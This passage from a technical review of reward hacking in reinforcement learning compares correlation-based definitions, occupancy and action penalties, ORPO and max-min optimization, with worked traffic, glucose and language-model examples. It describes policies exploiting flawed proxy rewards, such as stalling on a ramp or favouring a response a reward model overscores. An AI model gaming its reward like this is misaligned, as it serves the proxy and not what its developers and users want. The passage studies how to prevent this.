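Under the reference policy, both rewards have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. The average product of their deviations is $(2.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1$, so $r = 1/1.25 = 0.8$. The optimized policy spends a fifth of the discounted time driving to the ramp and the rest parked. Its proxy return rises from 2.5 to 4.8 while its true return falls from 2.5 to −7.2, so this is reward hacking. The correlation is −1 over the two pairs the optimized policy visits.

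The true reward for parking has no effect on $r$, because the reference policy never parks. Even if that reward were −10 million, the correlation would still be 0.8. Liu and colleagues address this by training against the worst reward that fits the proxy.

Hacking can occur even when the correlation stays positive. If we add a sixth pair, in which the car creeps forward but still blocks the ramp, with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −9, then a policy that divided its time between parking and creeping would have a correlation of +1 over its own pairs and a very low true return. Correlation measures whether two rewards rise and fall together around their averages, so it can be perfect even when the average proxy reward is high and the average true reward is low. Someone who measured the correlation only on the trained policy could therefore miss the hacking.

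### Checks in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition on the three simulators, the tomato grid world and a language model. In each, they plotted the proxy and true rewards of state-action pairs from the reference policy, then did the same for a policy trained on the proxy alone. Under the reference policy, the two rewards rose together in all five environments. The policies trained on the proxy mostly reached pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that had been very unlikely under the reference policy. The correlations are shown only in plots, and the text gives no value of $r$ for any environment.

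The paper does give the true returns. For the trained policies, these are medians over five training runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |

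In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The reference policy there is trained on the true reward, but 10% of its actions are replaced with random ones to leave room for improvement.

The language-model setting has no true reward in the strict sense. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter one stands in for the true reward. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization. The fall from 16.37 to 9.16 therefore shows that the small model's scores stop agreeing with those of a better model, which is weaker evidence than a fall in how well the policy does what people want.

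All five environments were already familiar examples of reward hacking, so the check shows that the definition covers cases people call hacking. It doesn't test whether the definition excludes behavior they wouldn't call hacking. Riverraid would have been a useful addition, since optimizing its shooting-penalty proxy mostly raised the true score.

### A negative correlation for the same proxy

Pan and colleagues had also measured correlations, to find out whether agents only hack proxies that were bad from the start. They computed the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs for each of two saved copies of a network, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where the proxy reward was highest. Hacking occurred even though most correlations were clearly positive. The correlation was lower for the later copy, but still high.

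Of the four cases they tested, only the traffic proxy that replaces commute time with speed had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same proxy as their main example of a positive correlation. The two results don't have to contradict each other, because a correlation depends on which behaviour the data come from and what counts as one data point.

In the invented example, the correlation depends heavily on how often the reference policy parks on the ramp. Suppose it parks there for a share $p$ of the time and divides the rest equally among the four ordinary pairs. The covariance of the two rewards is then $(1-p)(1-31.25p)$. The correlation is 0.8 with no parking, 0.36 with 1% parking, and negative above 3.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues measured an imitation of human driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The networks in the earlier study were either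 barely trained, and so may have been prone to stalling there by accident, or trained on a proxy that rewards stopping.

Even for a single policy, the sign of the correlation can depend on whether each data point is a step or a whole run. Suppose the car never parks in half of its runs and parks for 2% of the time in the other half. Over all the individual steps, it parks 1% of the time, so the correlation is 0.36. But the proxy and true rewards both average 2.5 in runs without parking, while in runs with parking the proxy averages 2.55 and the true reward 2.25. If the runs don't differ in any other way, the correlation between whole runs is −1. Averaging over a run removes the ordinary variation in traffic, where speed and journey time agree, and leaves the effect of parking, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

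Pan and colleagues describe a correlation over 30 runs, which most naturally means that each data point is the total for one run, while Laidlaw and colleagues use individual state-action pairs. Neither group reports the other's measure for its own policies, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the policies' behaviour and how much from the choice of data points. Computing both measures for both kinds of policy would settle this.

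The disagreement matters for the definition because, with a barely trained network as the reference policy, the speed proxy might not correlate positively with the true reward. It would then not count as a proxy, and the car stopped on the ramp, the best-known example of hacking in these simulators, would not count as reward hacking.

The size of the correlation may also be informative. Pan and colleagues saw no hacking where the two rewards were highly correlated and the most hacking where the correlation was negative. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a definition that requires only a positive $r$ does not distinguish weak correlations from strong ones.

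### How the reference policy sets the threshold

The reference policy also sets how low the true return must fall to count as reward hacking, and this threshold differs between papers. In traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues give the reference policy a true return of about −2,280. Liu and colleagues reuse the released networks but report −1,004 on what they present as the same scale. The reason for the gap is unclear. The two papers' figures are closer for the pandemic (−12.26 and −12.01) and glucose (−72,600 and −79,700).

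The gap between the two traffic thresholds is large enough to change whether many policies count as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained their method in traffic with nine assumed values of $r$, and seven of these gave an average true return between −1,034 and −1,428. These seven results are reward hacking under the threshold of −1,004 but clear improvements under the threshold of −2,280.

The test is especially easy to pass in the pandemic simulator, where the reference policy scores −12.26 and training on the true reward reaches −2.65. A policy that scored −12.0 would not count as hacking, despite achieving less than 3% of the available improvement. It could impose restrictions that the public sees no reason for, as long as other gains offset the political cost.

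Laidlaw and colleagues accept that a policy can fall short of the best possible without hacking, and they wanted a definition that separates mediocre results from harmful ones. They also show that if the reference policy's true return is within $\epsilon\sigma_R$ of the best possible, any policy that does at least as well as the reference is also within that distance. This gives little assurance in the pandemic simulator, where the reference policy is far from the best known result.

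I think the threshold is best read as a test of whether training did harm, and that judging whether it did much good requires a separate comparison with the best achievable return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopted the definition in 2025. They describe it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, and they value its correlation requirement for limiting it to rewards that someone might reasonably optimize. They use it to prove that, under their assumptions, the repaired reward their method produces is not hackable. Their version of the definition covers only a policy that maximizes the repaired reward exactly. A trained network usually doesn't reach that maximum, so the proof doesn't directly cover the networks in their experiments.

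### Estimating the correlation

Computing $r$ requires knowing the true reward for at least some state-action pairs. The theory recommends penalizing departures from the reference policy with a regularization coefficient of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients instead of estimating $r$.

Working backwards from the coefficients that gave the best true return with their state-action chi-squared penalty gives an $r$ of about 0.98 in traffic and glucose and 0.9998 in the pandemic. Liu and colleagues instead searched for the $r$ that gave their own method the best worst-case return, and settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.7 for the pandemic. In both papers, $r$ is effectively a setting to tune, not a measurement of the correlation. The formula linking the coefficient to $r$ comes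 from a lower bound on the true return, so the coefficient that works best need not correspond to the actual $r$.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose $r$ when it is unknown. They suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs, perhaps by asking people to label them. The sample correlation then estimates $r$. Fisher's z-transformation gives a confidence interval for it, and a cautious designer could set $r$ to the lower end of that interval.

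Such a sample can miss the rare events that matter most. In the example where the reference policy parks 1% of the time, the real correlation is 0.36. A random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no parked car. If it contains none, the estimate would be close to 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.86, whose lower end is twice the real value.

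## Penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy

An overestimate of $r$ matters because $r$ sets the strength of a training penalty. The penalty discourages the agent from leaving the reference policy, so the agent maximizes

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two policies are and $\lambda$ is the regularization coefficient. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent maximizes the proxy alone and, on these simulators, hacks it. With a very large $\lambda$, it stays at the reference policy and gains nothing. Somewhere in between, it may improve on the reference policy without reaching the situations where the proxy fails. Whether such a middle range exists depends on what $D$ measures.

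### Two measures of departure

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model learned from people's judgments. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to those it gave before this training, and it acts on action distributions. For an environment with many steps, the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues give is equivalent to

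$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sum_{s}\mu_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the trained policy spends in state $s$. The penalty is therefore an average, over the states the agent reaches, of the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions. It is cheap to compute, because both networks output their action probabilities.

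Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the difference between the policies' occupancy measures instead:

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}$$

The chi-squared divergence is zero when both policies distribute their time in the same way. It divides by $\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, so it becomes large when the trained policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes.

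### Small changes with lasting effects

The two penalties differ most when an action has consequences that the agent can't undo. Suppose a policy starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of entering a bad state that it can never leave. Suppose also that training raises this chance to 2%.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping at each step | 1% | 2% |
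| Chance of having slipped after 100 steps | 63% | 87% |
| Discounted share of time in the bad state ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 50% | 66% |

In the good state, the KL divergence between the two action distributions is about 0.004 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In the bad state it is zero if both policies act alike there, so the agent is not penalized for staying. Averaged over the run, the action penalty is about 0.0013 nats. The KL divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is 0.057 nats, more than 40 times as large.

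A larger $\lambda$ could make up for the difference in size. But an action penalty would still penalize doubling the probability of the slip only as much as doubling the probability of any other 1% action in the good state, including one with no lasting effect.

Insulin dosing is a similar case. Laidlaw and colleagues find that a trained glucose policy is a little more likely than its reference policy to give slightly less insulin, because the proxy penalizes insulin use. The two policies look almost the same at any single decision. But the agent makes 288 decisions a day, and the missing insulin adds up until the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty accounts for the time spent at those levels.

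### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the occupancy penalty. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any proxy with correlation $r > 0$ under the reference policy, and to any policy $\pi$ that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward. Then

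$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. The designer can't measure it. The right side contains only the gain in proxy return, the correlation and the divergence.

The proof is short. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference $U = \tilde Z - rZ$ is the part of the proxy that a linear function of the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, $U$ has mean 0 and variance $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Under the policy $\pi$, its mean is

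$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U] = \sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})\,U = \sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\,U\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}$$

The first step holds because $U$ averages zero under the reference policy. The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products can't exceed the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here, those two sums are the variance of $U$ and the chi-squared divergence. Since the mean of $U$ is the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain, rearranging gives the theorem.

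For example, suppose $r = 0.6$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.8$. If a policy gains 0.6 standard deviations on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, the penalty term is $0.8 \times 0.707 = 0.566$, and the true return must rise by at least $(0.600-0.566)/0.6$, or about 0.06 standard deviations. If another policy gains 0.7 at a divergence of 1.0, the penalty term is 0.8 and the bound is $-0.17$, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement in true return even though the proxy gain is larger.

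The deciding quantity is the proxy gain relative to the distance. By the same inequality, a policy's proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so with $r = 0.6$ it needs more than 80% of that maximum. The first policy reaches 85% and the second reaches 70%.

The penalty coefficient follows directly. Multiplying the right side of the theorem by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping the reference policy's return, which training can't change, leaves

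$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}$$

This is the occupancy objective with the coefficient given earlier, $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

For any given policy, the theorem's bound rises with the correlation $r$ despite the factor $1/r$, so a weaker correlation does not guarantee a larger gain. The main text of *Correlated Proxies* wrongly describes the bound as decreasing in $r$. According to the lemma it cites, the bound is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which is $0.33\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.6$ and $0.05\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.1$.

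### Real improvements that the penalty rejects

The theorem doesn't guarantee that some policy can raise the bound above zero. The invented traffic example from the discussion of the definition shows why. Its reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four ordinary situations, the correlation is 0.8, and the theory's coefficient is $1.118 \times 0.6 = 0.67$. Suppose training can move 10% of the car's time from one situation to another.

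| Change | Proxy return | True return | Penalty | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From braking in a queue to driving on a clear road | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.19 | +0.11 |
| From braking in a queue to merging | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| From merging to waiting on the ramp | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.19 | −0.09 |

The change from braking to merging improves both the proxy and true rewards but lowers the penalized objective. If the agent could only exchange braking for merging, keeping the reference policy would maximize that objective. The change from merging to waiting has the same proxy gain and the same divergence, but it lowers the true reward. An objective that depends only on proxy gain and divergence scores both changes the same, so it can't rule out the harmful one without ruling out the good one too.

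Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. They also prove that for any such $r$, there is an environment where the bound can be positive and the policy that maximizes the bound also maximizes the true reward. So a designer can't tell from $r$ alone whether the penalty leaves room for improvement.

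The reference policy's own bound is zero, so a policy that exactly maximizes the objective with the correct coefficient is still guaranteed a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. However, a real training run only approximates the maximum, and a coefficient based on an overestimate of $r$ removes the guarantee.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, includes a test of how often a useful coefficient exists in small grid worlds. For each of ten random seeds, the researchers trained a safe policy, a hacking policy on the observed reward and an "oracle" policy on the true reward. They then looked for any positive $\lambda$ at which the penalized objective ranked the oracle first. If the hacking policy has the highest observed return and is also furthest from the safe policy, a suitable $\lambda$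 has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{oracle}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{oracle}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where each $J$ is an observed return and each $D$ a distance from the safe policy. Below this range the hack wins, and above it the safe policy wins.

Often no value of $\lambda$ was suitable. The researchers turned the learned action values into behaviour in two ways, soft-Q and $\epsilon$-greedy. The results below show how many of the ten seeds had a suitable $\lambda$ when the distance was the square root of chi-squared.

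| Policy type | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that an occupancy penalty can block the best policy along with the hack, but weaker evidence that the penalty is useless. The test ranks only three finished policies, and training could produce a fourth that beats the safe policy without matching the oracle. Laidlaw and colleagues used a different reference policy in their own version of the tomato world, and their trained agents performed much better than that policy.

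### States the reference policy never visits

The theorem also requires the trained policy to stay within the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. If the reference policy never parks on the ramp, any time spent parked makes the chi-squared divergence infinite, and the bound falls to minus infinity. This is reasonable, because the correlation contains no information about the true reward for parking. But the exact penalty also forbids every other new state-action pair, including good ones, so a traffic agent couldn't adopt a safer way of merging that involved one.

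The penalty can also compare only the states the two policies visit and ignore their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for this version when both rewards depend only on the state. The traffic rewards include a term for acceleration, which the agent chooses, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

### No general guarantee for action penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action distributions can't offer a similar guarantee for all environments. Their theorem covers every f-divergence and any increasing function used to scale the penalty. An f-divergence averages some function of the ratio between two probabilities; KL and chi-squared are both examples. For each such penalty and each $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy where some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalized objective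 but has a lower true return.

The proof uses an environment with four states, in which the agent's actions matter only in the third.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Can the agent leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | Yes, to state 4 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | No |

The reference policy slips from state 3 to state 4 with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the other policy slips twice as often. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, as in the earlier example. If $r = 0.6$, the reference policy spends 40% of the discounted time in each of the first two states and 10% in each of the other two, and its proxy and true returns are both zero. Doubling the chance of a slip reduces the time in state 3 to 6.7% and increases the time in state 4 to 13.3%. This raises the proxy return by 0.066 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

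The action KL penalty for this change is only 0.00026, so $\lambda$ would have to be above about 250 for the penalty to outweigh the proxy gain. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and slips of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would have to be above about 2,600. For any fixed $\lambda$, the penalty is too small to prevent such a change once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. With the theory's coefficient of 0.8, the occupancy penalty is 0.12 when $\gamma = 0.99$. This exceeds the proxy gain, so the change lowers the objective, as it should.

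The proof depends on fixing the penalty before choosing the discount factor. A designer who knows the discount factor could divide the coefficient by $1-\gamma$, which means summing the KL divergence over the steps instead of averaging it. A constant of about 2.6 would then be enough in both cases above. The counterexample doesn't rule out this kind of penalty, but it doesn't show that it works in general.

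### When the two penalties are the same

Action penalties seem to work well for language models, and Laidlaw and colleagues offer an explanation. In the usual form of RLHF, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model gives one response, and the reward model scores it. The model has no influence over which prompt it gets, and there is no later step at which a small change could do lasting damage. If $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of prompt $s$, the occupancy of a prompt and response is $\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, and $\mu_0(s)$ cancels from the ratio of two policies' occupancies. For every f-divergence, the occupancy divergence therefore equals the action divergence averaged over prompts.

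One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action and the text so far as the state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL penalties on actions and on occupancy still agree if the action penalty is a discounted sum over tokens instead of an average. Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets both conditions, since the text so far records every earlier choice. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, many sequences of accelerations can lead to nearly the same arrangement of cars.

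Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to stop agreeing as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tasks with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the KL result seems to hold even when users' replies are random, because those replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel in the ratio. If the state is something the transcript leads to, such as the contents of a database, many transcripts can produce the same state, and the penalties no longer agree. The result for separate tokens also covers only KL, so chi-squared penalties on tokens and on occupancy can differ.

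### Why chi-squared rather than KL

A penalty on occupancy can use either KL or chi-squared divergence. Both can be written as the average of a function of the log-ratio $d = \log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$ over the trained policy's behaviour. KL averages $d$, while chi-squared averages $e^d - 1$. As a state-action pair becomes rarer under the reference policy, its contribution grows linearly in $d$ for KL and exponentially for chi-squared.

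An invented traffic policy parks on the ramp 80% of the time and drives on a clear road the rest of the time. The table gives its distance from a reference policy that parks only occasionally and divides the rest of its time equally among the four ordinary situations.

| Reference policy's share of time parked | KL | Chi-squared | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 63 | 7.9 |
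| 1 in 10,000 | 7.1 | 6,399 | 80 |

When parking becomes 100 times rarer under the reference policy, KL only about doubles, while the square root of chi-squared, which the objective uses, grows tenfold.

This matters most when the proxy is badly wrong about a very rare response. Suppose one response in a million under the reference policy gets a proxy reward of 1,000 by mistake, while its true reward is average. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time raises its mean proxy reward by 10 without improving the true reward. The KL divergence is only 0.08, so a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 barely reduces the gain. The square root of chi-squared is about 10. If real differences in quality give the true reward a variance of 1, and the proxy matches it apart from the mistake, the proxy has a variance of 2 and $r$ is 0.71. The theory's coefficient is then $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$, and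 the chi-squared penalty almost exactly cancels the gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this problem for RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while doing no better than the original model on what people want. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty leads to better outcomes. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so a KL penalty may be adequate for them. They warn that later sources of reward could have heavy tails, which are common in real-world data. Moving a KL penalty from actions to occupancy wouldn't solve this, because the two penalties are the same in the one-response setting.

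### How ORPO works

The occupancy penalty is harder to compute than the action penalty, because no network outputs its own occupancy measure. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates the penalty during training. Each round has five steps.

1. The program runs the current policy and the reference policy in the simulator and collects the same number of runs from each.

2. It trains the discriminator $\hat d$, a network that receives a state and action and outputs a number, to minimize
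$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log(1+e^{-\hat d(s,a)})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\log(1+e^{\hat d(s,a)})\right]$$
The first term pushes the output up on the current policy's data, and the second pushes it down on the reference policy's. At the exact minimum, the output equals the log-ratio of the two occupancies.

3. It estimates the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{\hat d} - 1$ over the current policy's data.

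4. It lowers the proxy reward at each step of the current policy's runs by $\lambda\,(e^{\hat d} - 1)/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$, where $\hat\chi^2$ is the estimated divergence. Where $\hat d$ is negative, this raises the reward.

5. It updates the policy on these new rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update.

PPO requires an objective that is a sum of single-step rewards, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ depends on the whole occupancy measure. The formula in step 4 therefore uses the derivative of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with respect to the occupancy of one state-action pair, which is $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times this derivative from the reward moves the policy in the right direction. The $-1$ in the formula only shifts the reward by the same amount at every step. For a KL penalty,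 the new reward is $\tilde R - \lambda\hat d$.

In the invented example, one policy parks 80% of the time and the reference policy parks 1% of the time. An exact discriminator would output $\log 80$, or about 4.4, for a parked car. With the theory's coefficient of 1.06, the reward for parking falls from 5 to about −5.6 and the reward for a clear road rises slightly, from 4 to 4.03, so the next update favours driving. As the car parks less, the ratio of the two parking rates falls and the penalty shrinks, so each round needs a freshly trained discriminator and a new estimate.

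Exponentiating a network's output makes training unstable because a moderate error in $\hat d$ becomes a huge error in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty term to a fixed range. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. They also leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence. This estimate is in the denominator, so leaving out large values if anything strengthens the penalty.

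Clipping has the opposite effect and weakens the link with the theorem. The exact penalty for a pair that the reference policy never visits is infinite, but the clipped penalty is finite, so a high enough proxy reward can outweigh it. The limit is 0.1 in the pandemic simulator, 10 in traffic and 10 billion for glucose, where it can hardly ever matter. Making the limits ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, which suggests that the agents weren't relying on the penalty being finite.

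The discriminator's output only approximates the log-ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it closely matched the exact value in the glucose simulator, but the policy they tested was trained with ORPO, so its glucose levels overlapped with the reference policy's. The discriminator has less data to learn from far from the reference policy, and if the two sets of runs don't overlap at all, its training loss keeps falling as its output grows without limit. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem when states and actions are discrete by counting the visits to each state-action pair.

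A language model that gives one response needs no discriminator, because the program can compute the probability of a response under both models. Laidlaw and colleagues add this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 2\right)$$

Its average over the trained model's responses is $\lambda$ times the chi-squared divergence. This version leaves out the square root, so the theorem's formula for $\lambda$ doesn't apply to it directly.

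### From the 2023 workshop paper to the theorem

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced ORPO in a 2023 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested it in a grid world and on autonomous vehicle control. The early 2024 version kept the title, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, and included the glucose and pandemic simulators.

*Correlated Proxies*, later in 2024, added the definition based on correlation, the theorem that depends on it, and the language-model experiments. Its argument for chi-squared is based on the theorem, while the argument for occupancy is older and came from examples such as the car beside the cliff. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had used a discriminator in 2016 for imitation learning, to make an agent's occupancy match a demonstrator's. In July 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues had also proposed replacing KL with chi-squared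 for training language models on preference data, and Laidlaw and colleagues call this the work closest to their own. Liu and colleagues later kept the correlation condition and derived a tighter worst-case bound from it.

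## Training against the worst reward that fits the proxy

A designer who knows only the proxy and its correlation with the true reward can't tell which of many possible rewards is the true one. The bound behind ORPO holds for all of them, but it is often lower than it needs to be. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) calculate the lowest return a policy could have under any reward that fits the proxy, then train the policy to make that return as high as possible. They call this max-min optimization.

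### Finding the worst reward

The method treats a whole set of rewards as possibly true:

$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{R : \text{under } \pi_{\text{ref}},\ R \text{ has mean } M, \text{ standard deviation } V \text{ and correlation } r \text{ with } \tilde R\right\}$$

The policy solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, R)$$

The values of $M$ and $V$ don't affect which policy ranks first. Changing $M$ adds the same amount to every policy's return, and changing $V$ multiplies every policy's worst-case change from the reference policy by the same factor. Liu and colleagues therefore set $M = 0$ and $V = 1$.

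Let $P$ be the proxy, rescaled in the same way to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then has the form

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$$

where $W$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The first part is fixed, so the worst reward is the one whose $W$ has the lowest average under the trained policy.

That average depends on how the policy's occupancy differs from the reference policy's. With $L = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, the average of $W$ under $\pi$ equals the average of $(L-1)W$ under the reference policy. The mean square of $L-1$ is the chi-squared divergence. Part of $L-1$ lies along the proxy, and the mean square of that part is $G^2$, where $G$ is the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations. $W$ can't exploit this part because it is uncorrelated with $P$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest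 possible average of $W$ is therefore $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$, and the worst-case return is

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) - G^2}$$

Liu and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Because the set of rewards isn't convex, this method could find a local minimum that isn't the global one. They rule this out by showing that the rewards form the surface of a sphere, where a linear function has only one local minimum.

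The worst reward is lowest where the trained policy spends much more time than the reference policy, after adjusting for what the proxy explains. In the invented traffic example, moving 10% of the car's time from merging to waiting on the ramp raised the proxy return by 0.1 and lowered the true return by 0.1. For that change, the new formula gives a worst case of exactly −0.1 in the original units, while ORPO's bound gives −0.11. The example's true reward therefore happens to be the worst possible under the new formula.

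The set fixes the correlation at exactly $r$, but for a policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case improves as $r$ rises, so a designer who underestimates the correlation still gets a valid lower bound. As with ORPO's bound, the worst case is minus infinity for a policy that spends any time in state-action pairs the reference policy never visits.

### The new objective beside ORPO's

Dividing the worst-case return by $r$ makes it easier to compare with ORPO's objective, written here for the rescaled proxy:

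$$\text{ORPO:}\quad G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Max-min:}\quad G - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

The max-min objective and ORPO reward the proxy gain equally, but the max-min coefficient is larger by a factor of $1/r$. This hardly matters at $r = 0.9$, where the coefficients are 0.48 for max-min and 0.44 for ORPO, but at $r = 0.3$ they are 3.18 and 0.95. As the correlation approaches zero, the max-min coefficient grows without limit, while ORPO's never exceeds 1 on this scale.

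Max-min also subtracts the squared proxy gain from the divergence. If a policy changes its occupancy exactly in proportion to the proxy, then $\chi^2 = G^2$ and the penalty disappears. Such a change is safe because every reward in the set has to agree with the proxy to degree $r$, but ORPO still penalizes it.

The two bounds on the true return are usually close. With $r = 0.6$, a proxy gain of 0.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, the new bound is $0.36 - 0.8 \times 0.374 = 0.061$ standard deviations, and the older one is 0.057. With the same $r$, a gain of 0.7 and a divergence of 1, the new bound is −0.151 and the older one is −0.167.

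The new bound is never looser. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every reward in the set, including the worst, so its bound can't be above the minimum that the new formula gives. The same follows from subtracting the old bound from the new:

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\left(\sqrt{\chi^2} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,G - r\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}\right) \ge 0$$

The difference and both bounds are zero when $G = \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Both bounds are positive when the gain is larger and negative when it is smaller, so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. The tighter bound changes the size of the guaranteed improvement, and therefore which policy ranks first, but it doesn't show any additional policy to be safe.

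### Assuming a weighted sum of known features

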